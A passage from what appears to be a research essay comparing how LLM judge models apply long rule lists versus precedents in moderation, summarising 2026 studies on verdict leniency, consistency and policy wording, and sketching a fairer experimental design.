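Newer models also have trouble with long lists of rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's specification for its own models. Each judge assessed 500 exchanges, once with all the rules in one request and once with a separate request for each rule. In one exchange, a chatbot recommends melatonin for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against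 giving regulated advice, but none when it was given the whole list.

All six models were more lenient with the full list. Verdicts differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, and nearly all the differences were towards leniency. Liao and colleagues also counted how often the overall verdict contradicted the separate verdicts, treating a violation of any rule as a violation of the list. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57.

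Part of that increase comes from false reports adding up across requests. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate requests, it will report at least one among 57 rules 44% of the time, even when the reply breaks none. The full-list verdict could be the better one in many of these cases, but we can't tell without a target outcome. Still, it clearly matters whether a judge sees rules together or one at a time. This adds to the doubts about Chen and Zhang's 2025 comparison, which used separate requests only for the past cases.

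Asking the judge for a verdict on every rule before the overall one made three of the six models more consistent and two less consistent, so it isn't a dependable remedy. Rewriting the list to state how the rules relate to each other helped, as did training a judge to match its own separate verdicts.

### What a fair test of rules would include

The fairest test would compare precedents with guidelines that experienced moderators have written for difficult comments. The researchers would find the clauses on which judges disagree and settle their meaning using past decisions that aren't part of the test. The rules and the precedents would then come from the same archive, so neither would contain information that the other lacks. The experiment would test whether a written summary of past decisions guides a judge as well as the decisions themselves.

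The judge should also get as many attempts with the rules as with the precedents, and researchers should try several wordings of the same rules. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewording a safety policy without changing its meaning reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the usual variation between runs. A small gain from better rules could therefore come from their wording rather than their content.

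Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that adding representative examples and context to scoring guidelines brought models' scores closer to people's, while more complex guidelines tended to move them further apart. Good guidelines would therefore often contain examples, but an example given with its correct decision is already a small precedent. To separate the effect of rules from the effect of precedent, the cleanest design would test short and detailed rules, each with and without cases.

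Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) ran part of this design in *UDHRBench*. Four models judged whether chatbot answers respected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights under three sets of instructions: brief ones, fuller ones that named the principles, and the fuller ones plus four examples labelled by people. Adding the examples hardly changed accuracy for three of the models (the OpenAI model's, for example, went from 89.2% to 89.8%), but agreement rose between every pair of models. Cohen's kappa for the OpenAI and Google models went from 0.69 to 0.77. The fourth model, Fanar, caught 45% of violations with the examples, up from 26% without them.

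This is some of the clearest evidence that non-binding cases can make models agree more when the rules stay the same. But it comes from older models and four fixed examples, rather than precedents retrieved for each new case. The two people who labelled the answers had also written the questions.

The objection is therefore stronger for agreement than for accuracy. He and colleagues show that judges can agree much more once someone rewrites a vague rule or tells them how to read it, so precedents aren't the only way to increase agreement. Jin and colleagues' results make it doubtful that longer rules alone would help, at least with weak models, although the strongest models judged Bluesky posts about as well with 3,000 words of policy as with examples. Neither study compared carefully revised rules with real precedents on cases that a community had already decided, so we can't yet tell how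 much of Chen and Zhang's gain in accuracy would remain if precedents were compared with better rules.
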